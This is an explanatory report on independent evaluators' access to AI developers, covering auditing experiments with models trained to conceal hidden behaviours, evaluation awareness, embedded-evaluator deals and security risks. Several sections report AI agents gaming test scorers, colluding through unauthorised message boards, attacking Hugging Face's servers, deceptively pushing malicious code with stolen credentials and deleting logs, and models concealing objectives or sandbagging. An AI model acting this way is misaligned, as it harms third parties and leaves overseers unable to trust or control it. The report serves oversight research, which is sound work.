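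The parity demand is the most persuasive part. If Anthropic thinks it has to steer a model to test it properly, an outsider who can't steer it is running a test that Anthropic considers incomplete. The blanket assumption may be sensible caution, but it is harder to accept because the mixed results above don't show that awareness materially affects every test. Apollo Research tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit directly from better access. Its argument still deserves consideration, since few others have as much experience of the problem.

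The figures for unspoken awareness are also only as reliable as the tools that produced them, and those tools are hard to check because a researcher can't look up whether a model privately recognised a prompt as a test. To label each answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § whenever it believed someone was testing it, and to keep both the symbol and any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before it appeared, using ten probes, 22 readouts from a tool called the Jacobian Lens, and *activation oracles*, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. None of these predicted the symbol reliably.

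That result is bad for anyone hoping to detect evaluation awareness from a model's activations, and the researchers consider their set-up an easy one in several respects. But their model mostly recognised exams. When they told it only that it belonged to the family of models that use the symbol, it marked 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The tools might do better or worse on the realistic scenarios that worry Apollo Research.

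The experiment also does little to weaken the case for steering. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probes could separate test prompts from ordinary conversations in all six models, and steering along the direction the probes had found changed how often several of the models mentioned being tested. A probe might be detecting only the style of benchmark questions, so its success doesn't prove that the model privately thought "this is a test". Either way, an evaluator learns something useful if steering makes a model's behaviour worse, provided she has checked that steering along an unrelated direction doesn't do the same.

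### Experiments that compare access levels

Researchers compare auditing methods by planting a secret in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective that involved exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. Four teams with different access investigated without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. So outsiders can uncover an objective that a model has been trained to conceal. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck, and Anthropic can't rerun the exercise with the same people, because they now know the answer. In a similar exercise, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

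Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent to get a larger sample. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to admit to it. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

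With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. With the most successful one, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs. This tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

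One hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it by chatting in only one of 16 runs. The agent succeeded in eight runs with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, and in 15 when a second AI model supplied varied first words for the target's replies. This last method needs no access to the target's internals.

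The white-box tools often found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheated on coding problems by writing programs that worked only on the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have done better. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it had to stop after about 25,000 *tokens*, or pieces of words.

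Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret and deny knowing it. One kind gave advice suited to a woman while claiming not to know the user's sex. The most effective technique was *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model continues. This and a related black-box technique succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of the three kinds of model. White-box tools also helped, but less. On the third kind, whose secret was a single word, almost nothing worked well until the researchers combined prefilling with other techniques, such as asking for the word in another language.

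These results do not support giving evaluators only an ordinary chat window. Prefilling counts as black-box because it involves only text, but a developer's API may not offer it. Cywiński and colleagues describe continuing a half-written user message as a non-standard form of access. An evaluator could reasonably ask for these features first, since they reveal nothing about the weights.

### When looking inside adds something

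A model's own explanations are the main alternative to white-box tools. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Some models were also trained to explain the rule truthfully, some to give a confident false explanation, and some to give none. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. It could also see the model's explanation or the output of one white-box tool. The best tool was *relevance patching*, which uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of the input contributed to the decision.

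| How the model explained itself | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| Truthful explanation | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| False explanation | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Asking the model for an explanation worked slightly better than examining its internals when the model was truthful, but misleading explanations did harm, and in those cases relevance patching helped. A real auditor doesn't know whether the model is being truthful, which is a decent argument for having both kinds of access. The gains from examining internals were modest, though, and tools that didn't rely mainly on gradients stayed within about one percentage point of the result from the ten decisions alone. With only three decisions, relevance patching led by about ten points when the explanation was missing or false, so it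 may be most valuable to an evaluator who can make few queries.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool can add. Let *A* be the best accuracy an auditor could achieve from the decisions and the model's explanation, and *A′* the best she could achieve with the tool's output as well. Then

0 ≤ *A′* − *A* ≤ √(*I*/2)

Here *I* is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much information the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor could already work out from everything else she has. If *I* is zero, the tool can't help. If *I* is 0.02 (in nats, a unit of information), the gain is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. The lower limit of zero assumes that the auditor uses everything she has perfectly. Real auditors can do worse with an extra tool, as the AuditBench agent did.

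All these experiments use models with artificial secrets, which can distort the comparison in either direction. Narrow training can leave obvious traces in the activations and make white-box tools look too good. Cywiński and colleagues found exactly this problem in an earlier draft of their paper, and fixed it by mixing unrelated conversations into the training data. But crude training can also damage a model and make the tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models by a gentler method. The more a model's general knowledge and conversation improved, the more one white-box tool, the *logit lens*, tended to improve at recovering the hidden rule. (The logit lens shows which words a model is leaning towards partway through its calculations.)

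In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in existing models instead of planting secrets in them. They changed the prompts to find out what caused the behaviour. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked AI agents to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour, with and without tools that read activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions, even though all three had done well in earlier experiments with planted secrets.

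This is probably the strongest evidence that such tools aren't ready to be relied on heavily in an evaluation. One of the three was the natural-language autoencoder, the same type of tool behind the 16% figure that Apollo Research cites. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour. However, Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other methods that change the activations, because these come too close to running the experiment itself. Their result is therefore evidence against tools that read activations, and doesn't show how useful it is to change them.

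### Whether evaluators need white-box access

Advocates of white-box access sometimes understate the reasons not to insist on it. The tools for reading activations are immature, and in the published comparisons they have usually done worse than careful questioning. They also take time to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of their white-box tools too long and noisy for the agent to use directly, and had to filter it several times to make it useful. Deeper access takes up the developer's staff time and increases the risk of theft or leaks. Even with it, evaluators may not reach a firm answer. METR had deep access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not get a robust measurement.

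Good black-box testing is enough to support many claims. An evaluator who gets detailed, correct instructions for a weapon from a model with its safeguards off has shown that the model can produce them, and analyzing its activations would add little to her report. Black-box testing is also enough for claims about how often a product refuses or whether a particular jailbreak works.

Black-box work gives the weakest support to negative claims about hidden behaviour, such as "this model does not deceive its users". The evaluator needs to find out whether the model would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching, and asking more questions of the same kind may only produce more good behaviour. She needs some way to change what the model believes about its situation. Editing o3's chain of thought did that, and Anthropic did something similar by steering, but neither is possible through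 a standard API. So Apollo Research seems right that tests for deception need more than black-box access, though its evidence supports the need for editing and steering better than the need for reading activations.

Giving some evaluators access to activations now may still be worthwhile, because interpretability tools are unlikely to improve on the largest models if only the developers' own staff can try them there. But that is a reason to grant access for research, and it shouldn't displace basic requests before a release. A team with five days and one model would probably learn more from a version with safeguards turned off, with prefilling and the raw chain of thought, than from spending three of those days getting an unfamiliar interpretability tool to run.

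## Arranging access to records, staff and premises

An evaluator can test a model for months and still not know how the developer trained it, what the company's engineers use it for, or why it once broke into someone else's servers. To get that evidence from the developer's records and staff, the evaluator needs procedural access, and often needs to work on the developer's premises.

### Questions that testing can't answer

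Suppose a model cheats on coding tests. An evaluator can measure how often it cheats and find prompts that make it cheat more, but she can't tell from its answers whether training rewarded cheating or whether the company already lets the model write code unattended. Asking the model about its training would produce little better than a guess, because models have no dependable memory of it.

| Question | Records that help | People who help |
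|---|---|---|
| How did the developer train the model? | Training data, the rules for scoring the model's answers, earlier checkpoints, notes on changes made during training | Researchers who ran the training |
| How does the company use it internally? | Usage logs, the permissions that agents have, alerts from monitoring systems | Engineers who work with the agents, staff who review the alerts |
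| What went wrong in an incident? | Transcripts with raw chains of thought, server logs, the settings of any safeguards | Staff who investigated it, and the victims |

An evaluator can do some of this work without visiting the company. METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and found it inadequate. For that review, Anthropic sent METR five passages that it had cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). For the *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, and access to their most capable internal models.

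Records often need someone to interpret them, as with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

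The outside investigators could see in the transcripts that agents took on work assigned by other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also gives a possible explanation that the investigators could not have learned from the transcripts alone. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

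### Seen, told and verified

The evidence from procedural access varies widely in quality, so evaluators should keep track of how they learned each thing. An evaluator has *seen* something if she examined the material herself. She was *told* something if her only source is the developer's spoken or written word. She has *verified* a claim if she checked it against evidence that could have shown it was false.

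The Hugging Face investigation contains all three. The investigators saw raw chains of thought, including one in which an agent discovers the message board and writes excitedly about finding other agents. OpenAI told them that nobody had redacted the transcripts. They noticed no sign of redaction, but this doesn't verify OpenAI's statement, because careful redaction might leave none.

They did verify that the transcripts covered most of the agents involved. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. (They put the share of the activity itself that they had at a bit over 90%, because many transcripts had small gaps.)

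Even if all 100 sampled messages had matched, the check couldn't have ruled out a gap of a few percent. With 3% of messages missing, a sample of 100 would still match completely about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). OpenAI also supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Comparing them is a good way to catch a careless omission, but it might not catch material that someone had removed from both.

A single sentence can mix these kinds of evidence. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It told Wijk and colleagues that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator rights over the relevant system that day, and they had no mandate to check this. It chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came that day. Wijk and colleagues had Hugging Face's own account and the transcripts for that date, and both agreed with OpenAI. A report that gave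 the two dates without comment would make them look equally well supported.

### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely. There were already many incidents to investigate, since the *Frontier Risk Report* had documented 44 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

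The proposal covers what happened and why. On what happened, investigators should establish:

- which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running
- how the agents' reasoning changed over the course of the incident
- whether they tried to deceive people or colluded with each other
- whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with its cause.

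To follow the agents' reasoning, investigators need complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran so that they can reconstruct events. To find out whether the agents would have gone further, they have to run the same models in similar situations. To investigate causes, METR asks to run *prompt-based classifiers* over the training data. These are AI models given an instruction such as "flag any case in which the agent tries to alter its own score", and they could show how often similar behaviour occurred during training. Interviews with staff help with nearly all of these questions.

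The most demanding request is for *ablation tests*, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see what changes. If a model trained without a certain set of hacking exercises no longer breaks out of its test environment, those exercises were probably part of the cause. METR treats these tests as an extra for especially thorough investigations, which seems sensible because the developer has to repeat some of the training.

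METR thinks the full programme could take weeks or months. It also allows for a narrower first inquiry that would give the public the basic facts sooner.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR got the narrower kind. On 29 July, a day after publishing the proposal, it agreed terms with OpenAI for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The team of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for two days each time, after they pointed out in their drafts that the data had gaps.

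The agreement limited them to seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. (It had: the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks went looking for ways to cheat.)

| METR's proposal | What the team had at OpenAI |
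|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, but not the internal model that ran about 95% |
| Complete transcripts or working environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Staff interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Whether the agents would have done worse | Outside the agreed scope |
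| Weeks or months | Six days on site, spread over less than three weeks |

The scope also excluded OpenAI's investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and events before and after the chosen dates. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising its systems after 13 July. The team could therefore describe one episode in detail but couldn't say how typical it was.

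The return visits made a large difference. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected that way are a poor guide to how many agents found the message board and stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team learned only on that visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name and not a phase of a project, as they had assumed. An evaluator who receives a dataset should ask how the developer selected it, and should try to get a second visit written into the agreement instead of relying on being invited back.

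OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests interfered with the analysis at first, presumably because a transcript of a hack looks a lot like a request for help with one. OpenAI then gave the team a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. It also raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by the third visit. The team used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. When an evaluator has only two days on site, problems like these need to be found before the visit.

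The team needed that much computing because they couldn't read the evidence themselves. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, they would total about a billion words, and three people reading full time at 250 words a minute would need roughly eleven years to finish. So the team gave much of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and spot-checked what they could.

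These agents did the analysis poorly. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and the team said they couldn't rule out deliberate deception in the analysis.

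Wijk and colleagues write that they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. A person read extracts, and software from the company under investigation processed the rest. That is closer to being told what the transcripts contain than to seeing them. With more time, they could have done many more spot-checks, but they still would have needed software.

### From the September pledges to Anthropic's tiers

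The employee-level access that Amodei and Altman pledged in September went well beyond visits of this kind. Earlier evaluators mostly came to test a model, while an embedded evaluator stays for weeks or months and can also look into how the company works.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Reuters describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
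- The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval.
- The top tier adds employee-like access.

METR was the only evaluator in the top tier of access. SecureBio started in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access afterwards. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

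Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to its systems, and encouraged its own staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. That encouragement may prove as valuable as the hardware, because staff who volunteer information can alert evaluators to problems they didn't know to ask about.

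Customer data, legally privileged information and the model architecture stay off limits, though it is unclear how much of the architecture is excluded. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, mentions only "certain model architecture details" and lists them among the things Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. METR might therefore be able to see some of the architecture but not publish it, or it might not see it at all. The difference matters to someone assessing whether a model could hide its reasoning, for instance, because they would want to know how much of its thinking the design allows outside the written chain of thought.

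Excluding privileged information (roughly, the company's confidential dealings with its lawyers) could also keep evaluators from seeing the frankest account of what went wrong in a serious incident. The company's lawyers may direct the internal investigation, and that account may then be privileged.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a leading AI company. This is a quick comment from a vendor, but the investigation at OpenAI supports his worry about the volume of reading. The comparison is also generous because bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there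 by invitation.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In November, by contrast, OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate task and the access it thought the task needed.

Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, quoted from the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. An outsider with good access to the model could begin to assess the claim about tests, but assessing the claims about training and internal use requires records.

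For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, together with relevant training data, test results, records of interventions in training, and behaviour that its monitoring systems had flagged. The words "selected" and "relevant" leave OpenAI much discretion over what it shares. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property, and chooses which staff the assessors can speak to.

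METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run so far. In this stage of training, the model tries tasks and the developer's scoring rewards success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it also plans a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less expansive than METR's own proposal for such assessments. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting model internals, will use those tools to monitor and debug training runs.

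The table sorts these arrangements by route, with the material in each cell. A dash means that press reports leave the point open.

| Arrangement | Physical | Procedural | Interactive | Kept back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Six days on site | Messages, transcripts with raw chains of thought, nine researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol, including a safeguards-off version | The main model in the attack, direct access to infrastructure |
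| METR at Anthropic, from October | Office space and hardware for six people | Internal systems close to those of the risk teams, conversations with staff | Advanced models | Customer data, privileged information, some or all of the architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Selected models and checkpoints | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
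| METR at OpenAI, from November | — | Training, test and monitoring records from one run | Checkpoints from that run | Other training runs, in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | Safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Models that OpenAI has approved | Anything not approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | — | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | — |

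### What "employee-level access" means

The September pledges did not specify which employee an evaluator should be compared with. METR proposed a useful standard in October, writing that people who evaluate unreleased models should ideally have the access to code (including the training code) and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have.

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer notices that a model has started deleting its own log files. She asks about it in the company chat, and an engineer on another team replies that he saw the same thing in May. She then opens the training code and finds a change from late April that might explain it. She didn't know in advance whom to ask or which file mattered, and she didn't need anyone's approval for either step.

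An evaluator at Anthropic could probably do something similar if the internal systems open to METR include the relevant code and messages. "Employee-level" describes those terms fairly, though "the access of the risk assessment team, minus customer data, privileged information and architecture" would be better.

An assessor from Apollo could not get past the first step at OpenAI. Von Arx complained to Boise State Public Radio about the lack of access to Slack, and said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Because of this rule, an engineer with a minor observation might not bother to contact them, and one with a complaint about his manager would have good reason to keep quiet. In its announcement,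 OpenAI promises only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is accurate but much less than Altman pledged.

Even the same access as employees may not be enough for an evaluator. OpenAI told the Hugging Face investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model behind most of the attack either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. An evaluator with exactly an employee's access would have been unable to test that model. The restriction may have been a sensible precaution, but an agreement should provide for such cases, perhaps by allowing supervised tests in an isolated environment.

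OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and ask OpenAI for official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

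Part of this reply is persuasive. The assessors have different jobs, which is a good reason for the differing terms that Mother Jones objects to. Goodfire, for example, doesn't need OpenAI's internal chat to study activations. The point about standards is weaker because, although there was no settled standard, METR had published proposals in July and October, and Anthropic had announced broader terms a month before. OpenAI may have good reasons not to show outsiders its internal messages, which presumably mix trade secrets with personal matters, but it could still have offered searches on agreed topics.

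The published terms had not visibly changed by 28 November, when Mowshowitz reviewed them. He welcomed the pilots and thought OpenAI had picked credible partners, but he concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI linked them to the voluntary White House accord from September without mentioning that commitment. He hoped the pilots would lead to fuller access.

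### The October dismissals

Interviews are useful only if staff feel free to talk. This became contentious in early October, when Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed, published a letter to the company's safety leadership.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job, and said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.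 He denied sharing any intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter adds that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement printed at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said that an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with assessors.

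Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI didn't say what information the three had mishandled, and it has a legitimate reason not to discuss former employees in detail. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but that hasn't happened so far. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors.

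But the dispute could make interviews less useful even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. An engineer who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR, and doesn't know which conversations, will probably say as little as possible. The three researchers warned of this effect on their former colleagues. A developer could reduce the problem by giving staff written rules about what they may tell an evaluator and whom to ask when in doubt. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews, with no manager listening.

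### Evaluators with other business ties

Developers choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises concerns about the evaluators' independence. The concerns are greater when an evaluator has something else to gain from the developer.

Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture's AI business, Faculty, whose parent company also promotes Anthropic's tools to its customers. Faculty's work is due to include testing models and assessing whether they behave as intended. It may do this honestly, but a bad result could hurt a product that Accenture is helping to sell. METR's free computing credits are a smaller concern, because the team at OpenAI spent them on the investigation.

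Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money could count in favour of Goodfire's independence, although a company that has had one such offer may hope for another. OpenAI also says that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may well be useful, but it would be clearer to call Goodfire a contractor than one of four independent assessors.

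## Protecting weights, trade secrets and hazardous material

The more a developer shows an evaluator, the more harm can follow if she is careless or dishonest, or gets hacked. The main harms are theft of the weights, leaks of trade secrets, exposure of personal data, and the spread of hazardous knowledge. They come from different kinds of access, and a measure that prevents one may do little about another.

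### What a developer risks

Theft of the weights is the hardest to undo, because a thief can keep running the model and can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. The risk is highest when outsiders hold a copy. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of Meta, which distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including the weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

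Someone can also make a rough copy of a model without access to its weights. In *distillation*, they send the model a very large number of questions and train another model to imitate the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through the ordinary API. So even an evaluator who can only send questions poses some risk of theft, especially one who also receives output probabilities.

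Trade secrets include training methods, the model's design and release plans. They leak mostly through documents, source code and conversations, and a small leak can make a larger one possible. Fortune (April 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. Fortune doesn't suggest that the contractor was an evaluator, but an evaluator could have similar access.

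Usage logs, incident transcripts and training data contain personal and customer data. An evaluator's account can expose this data even if she never looks at it. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that businesses connect to their customer records in Salesforce, and used the tokens to copy large numbers of those records.

Hazardous knowledge comes mostly from models with their safeguards turned off and from tests of dangerous capabilities. Unlike the other three harms, it can involve material that didn't exist until the evaluator produced it. A biologist who gets a model to write a working protocol for a pathogen has a dangerous file that the developer can't delete by closing her account. A list of working jailbreaks poses the same problem in a milder form.

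### The Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. They developed the ratings in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

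The rows of their Access–Risk Matrix are kinds of access, from sending queries to using the computers that run the model. The columns are kinds of risk. *Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model, and *safety bypass* means getting around the safeguards. Other columns cover tampering with the model, using it to cause harm, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work has ended. This table gives part of the matrix:

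| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing model internals | Medium | — | High | Medium |
| Training data | — | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | — | Medium | Medium | High |

A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps appreciably, and low means it contributes only indirectly. For example, reading internals rates high for theft because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them.

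Hurel and colleagues draw four conclusions:

- Every kind of access carries some risk, including ordinary queries.
- The ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest, while queries and evaluation results are the least risky overall.
- Stolen credentials and accounts left open make every other risk worse, so managing them matters in any evaluation.
- Training data mostly helps someone rebuild a model, while evaluation data can help someone get past its safeguards.

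The conclusion about credentials is probably the most useful, since fixing the problem costs little and doesn't depend on the exact ratings.

The ratings are easy to misread because they leave out how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Queries rate high for safety bypass, but anyone with the public chatbot can send queries, and finding jailbreaks is often what the developer wants the evaluator to do. A medium risk of losing the weights could easily be worse. The matrix also has no column for how much risk the evaluator adds to what the public can already do, which a developer should consider.

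The ratings also rest on little evidence. Companies disclose few incidents, some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the examples come from settings other than evaluation. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge this, call the ratings indicative, and want others to revise them as data comes in. They publish one rating per cell, so a reader can't tell where the experts disagreed.

The matrix also has gaps in coverage. It applies only to closed models and leaves out access by regulators and the police. Personal data has no separate column and falls mostly under accidental exposure. The paper's list of protections has no entry for tampering with a model, even though the ability to change internals is the greatest danger in the matrix. That danger is smaller if the evaluator works on a separate copy, because her changes then never reach customers. The matrix is a decent checklist for a meeting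 between a developer and an evaluator, but adding up its ratings would not produce a valid measurement.

### Protections and what they cost

Before giving an evaluator any access, a developer can check its security, screen its staff and have it sign a contract. Hurel and colleagues also suggest contract terms on destroying data, reporting breaches, and telling the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. Such terms apply to all four harms, though they can't undo a leak. Vetting takes time, which is a serious problem if it comes out of a five-day evaluation, and small groups may struggle to meet the requirements.

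Some contract terms could also damage the evaluation. Hurel and colleagues propose a ban on "distillation-style" logging, presumably meaning the bulk collection of replies that could train a copy of the model. But a biologist who has asked 6,000 questions needs to keep the replies as evidence after the contract ends, so that she can recheck her findings if someone disputes them. The contract should state what she may keep, where and for how long. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* adds that confidentiality terms should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

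Passwords and access keys that expire automatically prevent intruders from using a forgotten account. They barely affect an evaluator while she is working, but once they expire, she can't go back to check a strange result. A developer can keep the expiry dates and still agree in advance to reopen access for follow-up questions.

Company devices mainly protect documents, source code and personal data, because the developer controls what software runs on them and can block copying. The evaluator may lose her usual tools and have to write her notes, including criticism of the developer, on a machine the developer administers, so the agreement should settle who can read those notes.

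A supervised room gives more protection because the material stays in the building. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* describes on-site work as the preferred format for this reason, but says it is not yet feasible as a general system. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments may suspect foreign evaluators of spying. METR's work at OpenAI showed that voluntary visits are possible in the meantime.

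Having evaluators work in a room at the company protects weights better than trade secrets, because a visitor can't memorise billions of numbers but can easily remember one sentence about how the company trained its model. The evaluation also has to fit around travel and office hours, and an engineer may be less frank when a supervisor is sitting nearby.

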